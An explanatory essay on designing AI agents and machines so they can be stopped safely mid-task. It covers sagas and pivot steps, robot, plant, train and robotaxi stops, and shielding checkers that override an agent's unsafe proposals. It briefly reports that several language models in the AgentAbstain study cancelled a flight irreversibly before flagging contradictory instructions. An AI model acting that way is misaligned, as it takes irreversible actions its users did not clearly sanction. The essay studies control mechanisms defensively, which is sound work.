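To prove this, they take any run of a protocol that ends in a commit and consider what each site would decide on its own if the network broke at a given moment. Every site would abort at the start of the run and commit at the end. Only one site changes its state at a time, so there must be a first moment at which one site would commit while the others would still abort. If the network breaks then and the sites don't wait, one side commits and the other aborts.

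Agents that work across several companies' services use this kind of network. Skeen and Stonebraker note that after a timeout, the sender can't tell whether the recipient got the message. Clever design can make the periods when somebody has to wait shorter and rarer, but it can't eliminate them on such a network.

### Sagas

Locks suit transactions that last a second or two. Gray gives the example of a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer over several days. An airline won't lock a seat for a week while the customer chooses a hotel. It treats the booking as a complete transaction and commits it straight away. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent can't abort the booking and has to cancel it with a new transaction.

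Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this into a general method. A saga is a long job that someone has split into a sequence of short transactions, with other people's transactions free to run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations are C₁ to Cₙ, a saga that gives up after step j runs

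T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Backward recovery cancels a saga's latest step first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In forward recovery, the system looks up how far the saga got and continues from there, retrying the failed step.

Gray proposed that each completed step should return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it, to be kept in a log. After a travel agent books a flight and a hotel, the log contains one entry for cancelling each. If the agent then disappears, another program can read the log from the end and run the cancellations. OpenAI's fallback script for half-sent meeting invitations was hard to keep up to date, but with this kind of log, sending each invitation would add an entry for cancelling it.

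A compensation can't just restore the old value, because other people may have changed it since. Suppose a saga takes $100 from an account that holds $500, and the owner's employer then pays in $50, making $450. Setting the balance back to $500 would wipe out the employer's payment. Adding $100 gives the correct balance of $550. Gray points out that additions and subtractions can run in any order with the same result, and that one of IBM's systems already used this property. But he added that nobody knew how far the technique would generalize. Compensating by addition or subtraction also brings back the danger of repeating an operation, so each compensation needs a number that prevents it from running twice.

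A drawback of sagas is that everyone can see their halfway states, so cancelling one can leave effects that aborting a database transaction would not. While the travel agent holds the last seat on a flight, the airline turns another customer away. Cancelling the booking frees the seat, but the other customer may have bought a train ticket by then.

A saga that stops between two steps holds no locks, so it can usually stay paused longer than an open transaction. How long depends on the bookings' cancellation terms. If the hotel allows free cancellation until Saturday at noon, a trip that is half booked on Friday evening can stay paused overnight but not through the weekend.

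### One point of no return

Backward recovery needs a compensation for every completed step, while forward recovery needs every remaining step to succeed eventually. Many jobs cannot rely on either method throughout, because they include a step that may fail and cannot be reversed once it succeeds.

Researchers on multidatabase systems, in which one job spans several databases, found a way to combine the two. *Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bukhres, 1993) is part of this work, and Zhang (2001) lists the three kinds of step it uses. A compensatable step has a compensation. A retriable step will succeed if retried enough times. A pivot step is neither compensatable nor retriable. A job may contain at most one pivot step unless it has alternatives to fall back on.

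The safe order is to take the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. For a trip, the agent might reserve a refundable hotel room, buy a non-refundable flight and then email the itinerary. Until it buys the flight, it can back out by cancelling the room. After that, it can finish the task, since the only step left is an email that it can resend if the mail server is busy. The purchase is a single transaction, so it has either happened or not. If the request times out, the agent has to find out whether the purchase went through before it cancels the room or sends the email.

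Other orders can leave the job stuck. If the agent buys the flight and then finds every hotel full, the customer has a ticket but no room. If it emails the itinerary before the flight sells out, the customer has an itinerary for a trip that isn't booked. A second pivot causes similar trouble. If the agent buys the flight and then finds that a concert with non-refundable tickets is sold out, it can't finish the job or undo the flight purchase.

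Flexible transactions relax this by listing alternatives. Zhang describes how the system can run a different step when one fails. If the agent may book a different concert, or leave the evening free, the sold-out concert no longer blocks the trip. After the pivot, at least one route must always be sure to succeed.

However, "forwards" means finishing the job. A database engineer counts that as a success because it leaves nothing half done, but finishing may be exactly what the person who pressed stop wanted to prevent.

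Under the definition of a haltable state, the remaining steps count as a stop routine only if they fit within the allowed time and the harm limit. "Retriable" doesn't guarantee either. Suppose a step takes five minutes and works 90% of the time. Three attempts fit into 15 minutes, and if failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

That would meet a requirement of 99%. But failures often have a common cause. If the other company's server is down for an hour, all three attempts fail, even though the step will succeed eventually.

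For an agent that has to be safe to stop, the ordering rule should therefore also require that each step after the pivot either can wait until someone returns or is quick enough to finish after a stop command. The itinerary can usually wait until Monday, but the credit in a bank transfer has to follow the debit immediately.

### The shop's move in a safer order

In the online shop's original plan, the first new order made the move hard to reverse before anyone had seen how the new database behaved with real customers.

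Copying new orders back to the old database, as Google Cloud advises, allows the pivot to come later. In the reordered version, both databases stay in sync over the weekend, and the agent sends no emails until the shop has decided to keep the new one.

| Step | Kind | Way out if the agent stops just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records and test the copy | Compensatable | None needed, the shop runs on the old database |
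| Set up copying from the new database back to the old one | Compensatable | None needed |
| Turn orders off | Compensatable | Turn orders back on (2 minutes) |
| Switch the site to the new database | Compensatable | Point the site back and turn orders on (5 minutes) |
| Turn orders on | Compensatable | None if the new database is reliable, otherwise return to the old one |
| Stop copying orders back | Pivot | None needed if the new database has proved reliable |
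| Email the customers | Retriable | None needed, the remaining emails can wait |
| Make a final backup and delete the old database | Retriable | None needed |

The state after orders resume improves most. If the new database is the unreliable one from earlier, with its 5% chance of failing during the weekend, the agent needs a way back to the old one. In the original sequence, it would have to copy the new orders back by hand. If that took two hours with orders off, it would cost $120 and break both the 15-minute limit and the $100 limit, so the state would be unhaltable. With the two databases in sync, the agent turns orders off, waits for the last few to reach the old database, points the site back to it and turns orders on again. This takes a little over five minutes and costs a little over $5.

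Stopping with half the emails sent is also safer. In the original order, the shop might have had to return to the old database after telling half of its customers about the new one. Now the emails go out only when the move is final, and a separate program can send the rest if it keeps a list of who has already received one.

The two states with orders off are no safer to halt in than before. The shop must close briefly to switch databases, whatever the order of the steps, and during that time the agent still depends on its stop routine. Testing the copy beforehand keeps the closure short.

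The new sequence also lets the agent do everything up to the pivot on Friday evening and then halt. On Monday the owner can look at the weekend's orders and decide whether to go ahead. This requires setting up the return copy, and customers hear about the move a few days later. Even after the pivot, the owner could go back by moving all the new orders, but that would be a second migration rather than a quick switch.

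### What compensation can't repair

A log can undo only what its system is able to restore. Gray illustrates logging with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him undo his journey but not the killing of the Minotaur, because the Minotaur was not a protected object.

Compensations can also fail. The hotel may refuse a refund, or the account that should receive it may no longer exist. Gray's last resort is a message to a person that reads, "Help, I can't handle this". He thought this unsatisfying but better than the manual process of the time, since the log at least shows what the job has done and what still needs undoing. The message works if someone is there to read it. The shop's owner won't see a message from Friday evening until Monday, so the agent may rely on it only in states that will stay safe until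 then.

Other people may have acted on what they saw. Bruce Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, gives an extreme example in which a transaction has fired a missile. The compensation is to reduce the number of missiles in stock and "send apologies", which leaves the stock records correct. A database can check whether a compensation leaves its records consistent, but not whether it makes up for the harm.

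The rule that real actions wait until the end works only when those actions can be delayed. An agent that emails a supplier to ask for a price needs the answer before it can choose what to order, so it can't hold the email until the order commits. If the shop's customers need a link to log in to the new database, their emails have to go out when the site switches, days before the pivot. This is a serious limitation for language-model agents, whose work often consists of asking people and outside services for things, and it also constrains the transaction systems engineers have begun to build for them.

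In physical work, real actions may make up the whole job, so they can't be deferred until commit. A surgeon can't leave the incisions until the end of the operation, and an aeroplane can't wait until it has landed to move its wing flaps.

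## How do machines that cannot simply be switched off come to a stop?

A machine can't hold back its physical effects until the job is finished, so its designers have to work out beforehand how it will stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, gives them three options, which the motor manufacturer JVL sets out in one of its manuals:

- Category 0: cut the power to the moving parts immediately.
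- Category 1: use the power to bring the machine to rest, then cut it.
- Category 2: use the power to bring the machine to rest, and leave it on.

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the machine can't act on any further commands. A category 1 stop allows the machine to run a stop routine first, as long as the routine ends in a state that is safe without power. Category 2 is for machines that need power even at rest, for instance to hold a load.

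Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes category 0 and category 1 stops for a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swerve off its programmed path. A category 1 stop takes longer because the arm stays on its path until it is still. On the robot controller described in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors slow the arm and the power goes off after about one second. A tool moving at 1 m/s that slowed evenly over that second would travel another half a metre.

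The standard leaves the choice of stop category to a risk assessment and to what the machine has to do. The choice depends partly on what happens when the machine loses power. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load, and a heavy saw blade may spin for longer than if its motor had braked it. The choice also depends on whether the controller still works, since a controlled stop requires it. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault.

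According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and it overrides everything else the machine is doing. Both categories end with the power off, which suits a lathe, but some machines fall over without power.

### Walking robots

A walking robot spends part of each stride falling forward, and catches itself with the next step. If someone cuts the power in mid-stride, the motors can't swing the leg forward or keep the knees from folding. Brakes that lock the joints don't solve the problem, because the robot keeps its forward speed and can tip over its front foot.

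To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot in the right place, which roboticists call the capture point. A simple model treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height z above the ground, balanced on one foot. Let x be the position of the mass, v its forward speed, p the position of the foot and g the acceleration due to gravity. The mass then accelerates away from the foot at

(g / z)(x − p)

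If the foot lands ahead of the mass, this slows the robot down. If it lands too close, the mass passes over it and the robot keeps falling forwards. If it lands too far ahead, the mass stops short and falls back. During a step, the quantity v² − (g / z)(x − p)² stays constant, and it has to be zero for the mass to come to rest exactly above the foot. The capture point is therefore

p = x + v√(z/g)

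For a mass 1 m above the ground moving at 1 m/s, this is about 0.32 m ahead of the mass.

The robot also needs time to move its foot to the capture point. Suppose the stop command arrives when the mass is directly above the standing foot, and the other foot takes 0.3 seconds to land. By then the mass has moved 0.35 m and sped up to almost 1.5 m/s, so the capture point is now 0.82 m ahead of the old foot. If the robot's longest step is 0.7 m, it will need at least two steps to stop. In viability theory terms, the robot may still be in the capture basin of a standstill, but only while its legs have power.

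A legged robot usually needs power even to stand still, because its motors hold its bent knees in place. In a category 1 stop, the robot could take its last steps, sit down and then switch off, but that would be too slow for someone whose sleeve was caught in its arm. One compromise would be to cut power to the arms immediately and let the legs finish the stop. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

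### Process plants

Cutting the power in a chemical plant can be dangerous because reactions may continue without cooling. Suppose two chemicals give off heat as they react in a vessel cooled by pumped water. If the pump loses power, the mixture warms up, reacts faster and gives off still more heat, and the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. A safer sequence is to stop feeding in chemicals, keep cooling and stirring the mixture until the reaction has died down, and only then turn off the pump.

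Perez describes several layers of protection, each covering failures that the others may miss. An operator first responds to an alarm. If that isn't enough, an automatic shutdown follows, and relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. The automatic layer is a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, logic and shutdown valves. When a measurement such as temperature crosses a threshold, the system brings the plant to a safe state that engineers defined beforehand.

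Engineers commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state. For instance, a spring can close the feed valve unless compressed air holds it open, so doing nothing is the right action, at least for that valve. Cooling is harder to design this way and may need a backup generator or a tank high enough for water to run down by itself.

Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If it had worked as intended, the plant could have kept running normally with no reliable way to stop.

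American law allows for the time and people that a shutdown takes. Perez notes that when a federal court halts work because of imminent danger, its order can't exclude the workers needed to stop the operation "in a safe and orderly manner". At a plant with a reactor, for example, someone has to stay to cool it.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

The oil train in the Lac-Mégantic disaster stayed at rest only until its locomotives' air brakes had leaked too much air to help hold it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* compares the train's braking force with the force needed to hold it on the slope.

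| Moment | Air brakes (pounds of force) | Hand brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the engineer parked the train | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| When the train began to roll | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

When the engineer left, the brakes were 1.8 times as strong as they needed to be. The lead locomotive's engine stopped at 23:58. The pressure in its brakes held steady for the next 15 minutes, then fell by about 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute, from 69 to 27 psi. The train began to move at 00:58.

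With the engine off, the train was in a resting state only for periods shorter than an hour, but the railway meant to leave it until morning. Anyone checking it at midnight would have seen a stationary train with plenty of braking force.

The engineer had tested the hand brakes, but with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The rules required releasing all the air brakes first, to show whether the hand brakes could hold the train alone. The train passed the test with the help of the air brakes that later leaked. Someone testing whether a task can survive without its agent could make the same mistake. If the agent renews a password every hour for the program that blocks a shop's fraudulent orders, the shop will look safe until the first missed renewal, so a valid test has to keep the agent off past that point.

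The company required at least nine hand brakes on a train of this length, and the engineer had applied seven. Two more on the tank cars would have brought the hand-brake force to about 66,000 pounds, less than half the force needed, so following the minimum wouldn't have saved the town. By the Board's figures, twelve more would have been enough. In the Board's trial, applying eleven extra hand brakes took eight minutes.

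Several backups failed to help. Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled this feature. The tank cars had air brakes that come on when the pressure in the train's main air pipe drops, but the leak was too slow to trigger them. In a test on one car, the Board let the pressure fall by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and the brakes never engaged. On many locomotives, switching off the electricity applies the brakes. On this one, a previous owner had wired the device that does this directly to the battery, so the brakes did not apply when the firefighters switched off the breakers.

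The handover also failed. The railway could not reach an employee with experience driving and repairing locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. The foreman and the firefighters reported the train's condition to the railway's traffic controller and left.

There was a second, smaller runaway that night. The locomotives had broken away from the derailed cars and stopped on an uphill slope beyond the town centre. About an hour and a half later, while rescuers were at work, the front section of the locomotives rolled back towards the town and hit the rear section. Officials then tightened the hand brakes.

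A stopped machine may not stay stopped, even with an operator present. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013) describes how an engineer stopped an iron ore train on a steep slope in 2011, applied the hand brakes and waited for help. An hour later the train began to move, and the engineer couldn't stop it.

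### Driverless cars

A driverless car that can't finish its trip needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), part of a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might need it after a mechanical breakdown or a software failure, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, or when a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It reaches this state through a stop routine called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

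Where the car should stop depends on the circumstances. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may steer to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and put on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor may do best to stop immediately. ISO (2024) divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder, and sets out principles for choosing between them.

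The definition is much looser than that of a resting state. It doesn't specify how long the car must be able to stay there or how much harm is acceptable, and the only harm it mentions is a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk. Some drafters of new UN rules seem to have had similar doubts about the wording. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a May proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

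Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, matched its cars' responses to the severity of the fault, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The less a car could still do, the more likely it was to have to stop in a worse place. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. With a more serious fault, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. If the fault was worse still, it pulled over to the side of the road, or slowed to a stop while avoiding junctions. A car that had completely lost its main driving system stopped quickly in its lane.

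After a collision, the software in Cruise's self-driving cars had to choose between staying where it was and pulling over. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

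Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that how the car responded to a collision depended on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The software wrongly located her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A front impact would have led to an emergency stop.

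The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, a second error that Exponent counts as a contributing cause. The car finally stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against the pedestrian's body, which the software misclassified as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

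Neither error would have mattered if the car had waited. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was moving again. Koopman argues that a short wait for them would have been justified. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Staying still was not safe for the pedestrian either, since she was under the car and badly hurt, but it was better than moving. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her.

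In August 2023 a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and clogged the streets, and the city had repeatedly complained that robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the decision to design cars to move out of the way. A car stopped in its lane may be safe for its passengers while it holds up a fire engine. A limit on harm therefore has to include harm to other people, or the stop that is safest for the car will always look like the best one.

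Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in all, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have revealed the problem. Engineers have to create the situations that trigger a rarely used stop routine to find its faults.

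In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) adds that they must keep monitoring the vehicles' performance on the road. The rules aren't final yet. The countries involved have six months to object, a period that runs into 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

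### Surgery

Surgeons sometimes stop an operation halfway on purpose. A badly injured patient who has lost a lot of blood becomes cold, and their blood turns acidic and no longer clots properly. Several hours of repair can make all of this worse and kill the patient, even if the surgeon does every step well.

In damage-control surgery, the surgeon does only what is needed to reach a stable stopping point. For an abdominal injury, this means stopping the worst bleeding, closing or clamping torn bowel so it can't leak, packing the wound with absorbent pads and covering it temporarily. The patient then goes to intensive care, where staff warm them, give them transfusions and correct the acidity of their blood. The surgeon usually finishes the repair a day or two later.

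An open abdomen full of pads can be a resting state for a limited time in intensive care, but it would be a terrible state to leave someone in at home. The pads can cause an infection if they stay in too long, so the team has to plan the second operation before it pauses the first. The patient also goes through surgery twice, so stopping halfway does needless harm to someone strong enough to have the full repair at once.

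Surgeons also plan ways to end an operation early without returning later to finish it. When removing a gallbladder, the surgeon has to find and cut the small duct that connects it to the main bile duct. Inflammation can make the two ducts impossible to tell apart, and cutting the main one by mistake is a serious injury. The surgeon can then remove most of the gallbladder and leave the part nearest the ducts. The patient's symptoms may return, but the surgeon has avoided the riskiest cut.

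If a surgical robot breaks down, the patient still needs the rest of the operation, so the team has to take out the instruments and continue by hand. An instrument that fails while gripping an artery shouldn't let go suddenly or stay clamped indefinitely. Staff need a way to release it by hand, and someone has to be ready to control the bleeding. Most surgical robots only copy the movements of a surgeon at a console, who already knows how far the operation has got. A robot that operated by itself would need a surgeon who had followed its work closely enough to take over within seconds.

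### Choosing a stop under uncertainty

In all these cases, somebody chose the stopping point in advance, and in most of them something has to keep the stopped state safe, such as a cooling pump, a hand brake or a nurse. But a well-designed stopping point can still be wrong for the situation. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a minor side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

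Designers have to decide what a machine should do when it can't determine which state it is in. For a car that has just hit something unknown, the best default is probably to stay still until a person has checked. In a chemical plant, the best default is to close the feed and keep cooling. A robot in mid-stride can't stay still, so it has to take another step before anyone can check.

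## How can an agent keep to haltable states while it works?

A robot that has to stop in mid-stride must find somewhere safe to put its foot within a fraction of a second. An agent can avoid that kind of scramble by settling how it would stop before it takes each action. A checker, which is a separate program, looks for a stop routine that would still work afterwards and lets the action through only if it finds one:

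```
routine = a stop routine that works from the starting state

repeat until the task is done:
    if a stop command has arrived:
        carry out routine and halt
    action  = whatever the agent proposes
    results = every likely state after action
    new     = a stop routine that works from all of results
    if new exists:
        routine = new
        carry out action
    else:
        carry out the next step of routine
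```

The agent only proposes actions. When the checker refuses a proposal or a stop command arrives, a backup controller, which is a simple, trusted program, carries out the saved routine. The controller therefore has to work without the agent. For the online shop, it would need its own password for the website and the database.

The likely results must include a timeout that leaves it unclear whether the command took effect. A stop command can arrive while an action is under way, so the checker saves the new routine before the action starts.

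Suppose the shop's agent has turned orders off and proposes to shut down the old database before testing the new one. Restarting the old database would take three hours, which is over the 15-minute limit, so the checker blocks the shutdown and the backup controller turns orders back on. If the agent instead proposes to switch the website to the new database, the checker saves a five-minute routine for switching back and allows the switch.

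### Why one stop routine is enough

The loop never computes the whole set of haltable states, which is impossible for most large tasks. It only needs one working routine for the state the agent is in. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proved this for robots by induction, and the same argument covers the loop above:

- The agent starts in a resting state, where a routine with no steps works.
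- Suppose the saved routine works from the current state. If the checker accepts the agent's action, it has already found a routine that works from the result. If it refuses, the backup controller takes the first step of the saved routine, and the remaining steps work from wherever that leads.

Either way, the next state has a working routine, and so does the one after it. The argument holds however the agent chooses its proposals, even if it picks them at random. But it relies on a resting state staying at rest once the routine has no steps left, and an expiring database licence could prevent that.

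### From Simplex to predictive control

Engineers used this arrangement long before language models. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated main controller runs the machine while a simple backup stands by. Engineers work out beforehand the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe, and a switch hands over control before the machine leaves them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) explains that the safety proof then only has to cover the backup, which can be much simpler than the neural network it overrides.

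*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute the check automatically. The designer writes rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A program treats the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings, assumes the worst possible response at every step, and finds the states from which the agent can still guarantee that it will keep the rules. The resulting shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects its unsafe choices. For example, if a car is heading for a cliff, the shield makes it brake long before it reaches the edge.

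The shield needs a model of the surroundings, which can be crude but has to allow for everything that could really happen. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rules, so a model of the shop's move might need only a few states. To keep an agent haltable, the rules have to require that a resting state stays within reach. A rule against crashing isn't enough, because the spaceship that can hover forever but never reach its dock would satisfy it.

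Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, checks the agent's proposed actions during the task. It simulates each action, followed by the backup controller for up to a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action if the backup reaches a safe resting point without breaking any limits on the way, and can reject it if the simulation takes too long. If a running robot gets too close to a state it can't recover from, the backup slows it down until the learned policy's proposals pass the check again, so the robot doesn't have to stop completely.

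Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy, trained on 200-step runs, kept the pole within the limit on runs of that length. On 1,000-step runs, its safety score fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. The method assumes that the simulation is exact, actions have no random effects, and the robot can see every obstacle.

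In a fourth approach, predictive control, the machine searches for a new plan at every step. The plan covers the next few seconds and has to end in a safe set. The machine carries out the first action and plans again, and if it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one. Massiani and colleagues note that much depends on the requirement to end in a safe set. Without it, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from a wall, could adopt a two-second plan to drive straight on. The car wouldn't hit the wall during the plan, but it would end up 10 m away when it needs 40 m to stop.

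Searching for a plan can find ways to halt safely that a fixed backup would miss, but Bastani notes that researchers had mostly applied such checks to linear systems, where the search is fast. For software tasks, it is probably more realistic to write a few stop routines and have a program test which of them would work.

### When the model is wrong

With an imperfect model, the checker can accept an action that leads somewhere the saved routine doesn't work. The induction then holds only with some probability at each step, and the risks add up. Goodall's shield deals with this by setting a budget. If the agent may leave the safe set with a probability of at most ε over the whole task, and step t has a risk of at most εₜ, it is enough that

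ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε

This holds even if the errors at different steps are related. To keep the total risk below 1% over 500 steps, the checker can allow a risk of 0.002% at each step, or 1 in 50,000.

Goodall estimates the risk with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from recorded steps and gives an error margin with each prediction. The shield tracks these margins through the whole backup routine and accepts an action only if the machine is likely enough to stay within its limits. The designers must supply a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to be safe.

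The error margins also assume that similar states behave similarly. That is reasonable for a cart and a pole, but software can behave completely differently after one small change. A model trained on Knight Capital's July orders might have assigned high confidence to its predictions for August, even though none of the July orders carried the marker that set off the old code. An agent working on software needs a more cautious rule, such as refusing whenever it meets a kind of input it has never seen.

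### Learning when to turn back

If nobody can write a backup controller, the agent may be able to learn one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy returns the robot to its starting state, such as standing upright. Before each forward action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over.

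In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to rescue the agent by 78%, without making the task take longer to learn. A robot arm learned to push a puck as well as it did with ordinary training, but needed half the rescues. A running robot on a cliff needed less than about a tenth of the rescues and ran better, because it no longer spent time stuck at the bottom. The estimates came from a group of neural networks, since a single network proved unreliable in states it had never visited. Xie and colleagues later reduced rescues further, by up to 15 times compared with earlier methods, with robots that ask for help only when they predict they are stuck.

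Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of their method. The robot has to fall off the cliff to learn where the edge is, and the method treats every rescue as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), the agent makes most of these mistakes in simulation. It first learns a model of its surroundings from existing data. The model is a group of neural networks, and the agent treats their predictions as unreliable where they disagree. A filter then learns inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable areas. When the agent returns to the task, the filter replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The agent collects new data near the edge of the reliable area, which expands that area, so the next filter can be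 less strict.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on a cart that had to balance a pole and reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In both tasks, the agent failed at least 100 times less often during training than with any of three other methods. On the cart, it failed at most once in each of the ten training runs. It performed at least as well as the other safety methods, but worse than a method with no safety measures. The walker's performance soon stopped improving, which they attribute to the difficulty of expanding the reliable area with so many variables.

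This is a better model for an agent that works on a company's live systems, because the agent stays out of unfamiliar states until it has data from nearby states. But the filter prevents failure only for a limited period ahead. A walker that can stay upright only by continuing to walk would pass the filter. To keep the walker haltable, the designers would also have to count having no working stop routine as a failure.

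### Crossing a stretch where the agent can't halt

Some tasks have a stretch where the agent can't safely halt, however the steps are ordered, and the loop would never let the agent enter it. Suppose an agent has to update the software on a building's heating controller in winter. Writing the new version over the old one takes four minutes, and if anything interrupts the write, the controller won't start again.

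The best option is to shorten the period when the agent can't safely halt. If the controller has room for two copies of its software, the agent can write the new copy while the old one keeps running, then change the setting that decides which copy starts. This shortens the period from four minutes to perhaps a second. If interruptions come at random, once every 100 hours on average, the chance of an interruption occurring during it falls from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 360,000.

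If the controller has room for only one copy, the agent should finish everything it can before it starts overwriting it. It can download the whole file, check it for damage, and confirm that the battery is charged and its own login won't expire. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. Agents often get this order wrong. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to cancel and rebook a flight, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven cancelled the old flight before pointing out the contradiction.

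The agent can also ask the owner for permission before it starts a stretch of work that can't be safely interrupted. It should say how long the stretch will last and what an interruption would break. One approval has to cover the whole stretch, because stopping halfway to ask again would leave the task in the state the agent was supposed to avoid. Asking first also lets the owner pick a better time, such as a mild afternoon.

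A technician with a spare controller could stand by, or a separate program could finish writing the file if the agent stops. Either helper has to be ready before the agent begins and has to know how far the agent has got. If the helper can reliably finish within the allowed time and harm limit, its takeover counts as a stop routine, which makes the stretch haltable.

Sometimes the agent should decline. If the same update were for a ventilator keeping a patient alive, the agent should wait until the patient was on another machine.

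To allow a crossing, the checker needs an explicit exception for one fixed series of actions that has a high enough chance of ending in a haltable state. Someone also has to decide beforehand what a stop command will do during those four minutes.

### The price of caution

An agent that only enters resting states may get nothing done. Bastani tested a version of the shield that could keep the cart at rest but had no routine for bringing it back to rest. This version was perfectly safe, but the cart barely moved. With the full backup controller, the cart travelled much further, though on the shorter runs it still travelled less far than it did without a shield.

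Too much caution about uncertain estimates has a similar effect. Eysenbach and colleagues compared rules for combining estimates from several networks. In the grid world, an agent that turned back whenever any network gave a low estimate failed to solve the task at higher thresholds, because it never explored far enough. An agent that turned back only when all the networks gave low estimates explored efficiently. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference.

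The loop also rules out some worthwhile tasks. Suppose an agent is bidding for two neighbouring plots of land at successive auctions, and each is nearly worthless without the other. Once it has won the first, it can't back out without losing much of the money it spent, and it can't be sure of winning the second. A checker with a tight limit on harm would block the first bid, even if the owner is willing to take the risk.

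Refusals can themselves cause harm. If the shop's agent keeps proposing to shut down the old database and the checker keeps refusing, the backup controller turns orders on each time and the agent turns them off again, so the shop opens and closes all night. Every state in this loop is haltable, because the definition covers only harm that occurs after a stop command. The checker should give the agent the reason for each refusal and halt the task after a few refusals in a row.

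### A rough check for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no simulator for the mail services, databases and payment systems it uses. Its designers can instead label the tools by whether their calls can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes, from R0 for calls that only read data to R4 for calls that nobody can take back, such as sending a message to outsiders. The class can depend on the details of the call, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A private file edit can move to a safer class if the system saves the old version and confirms the save before making the edit.

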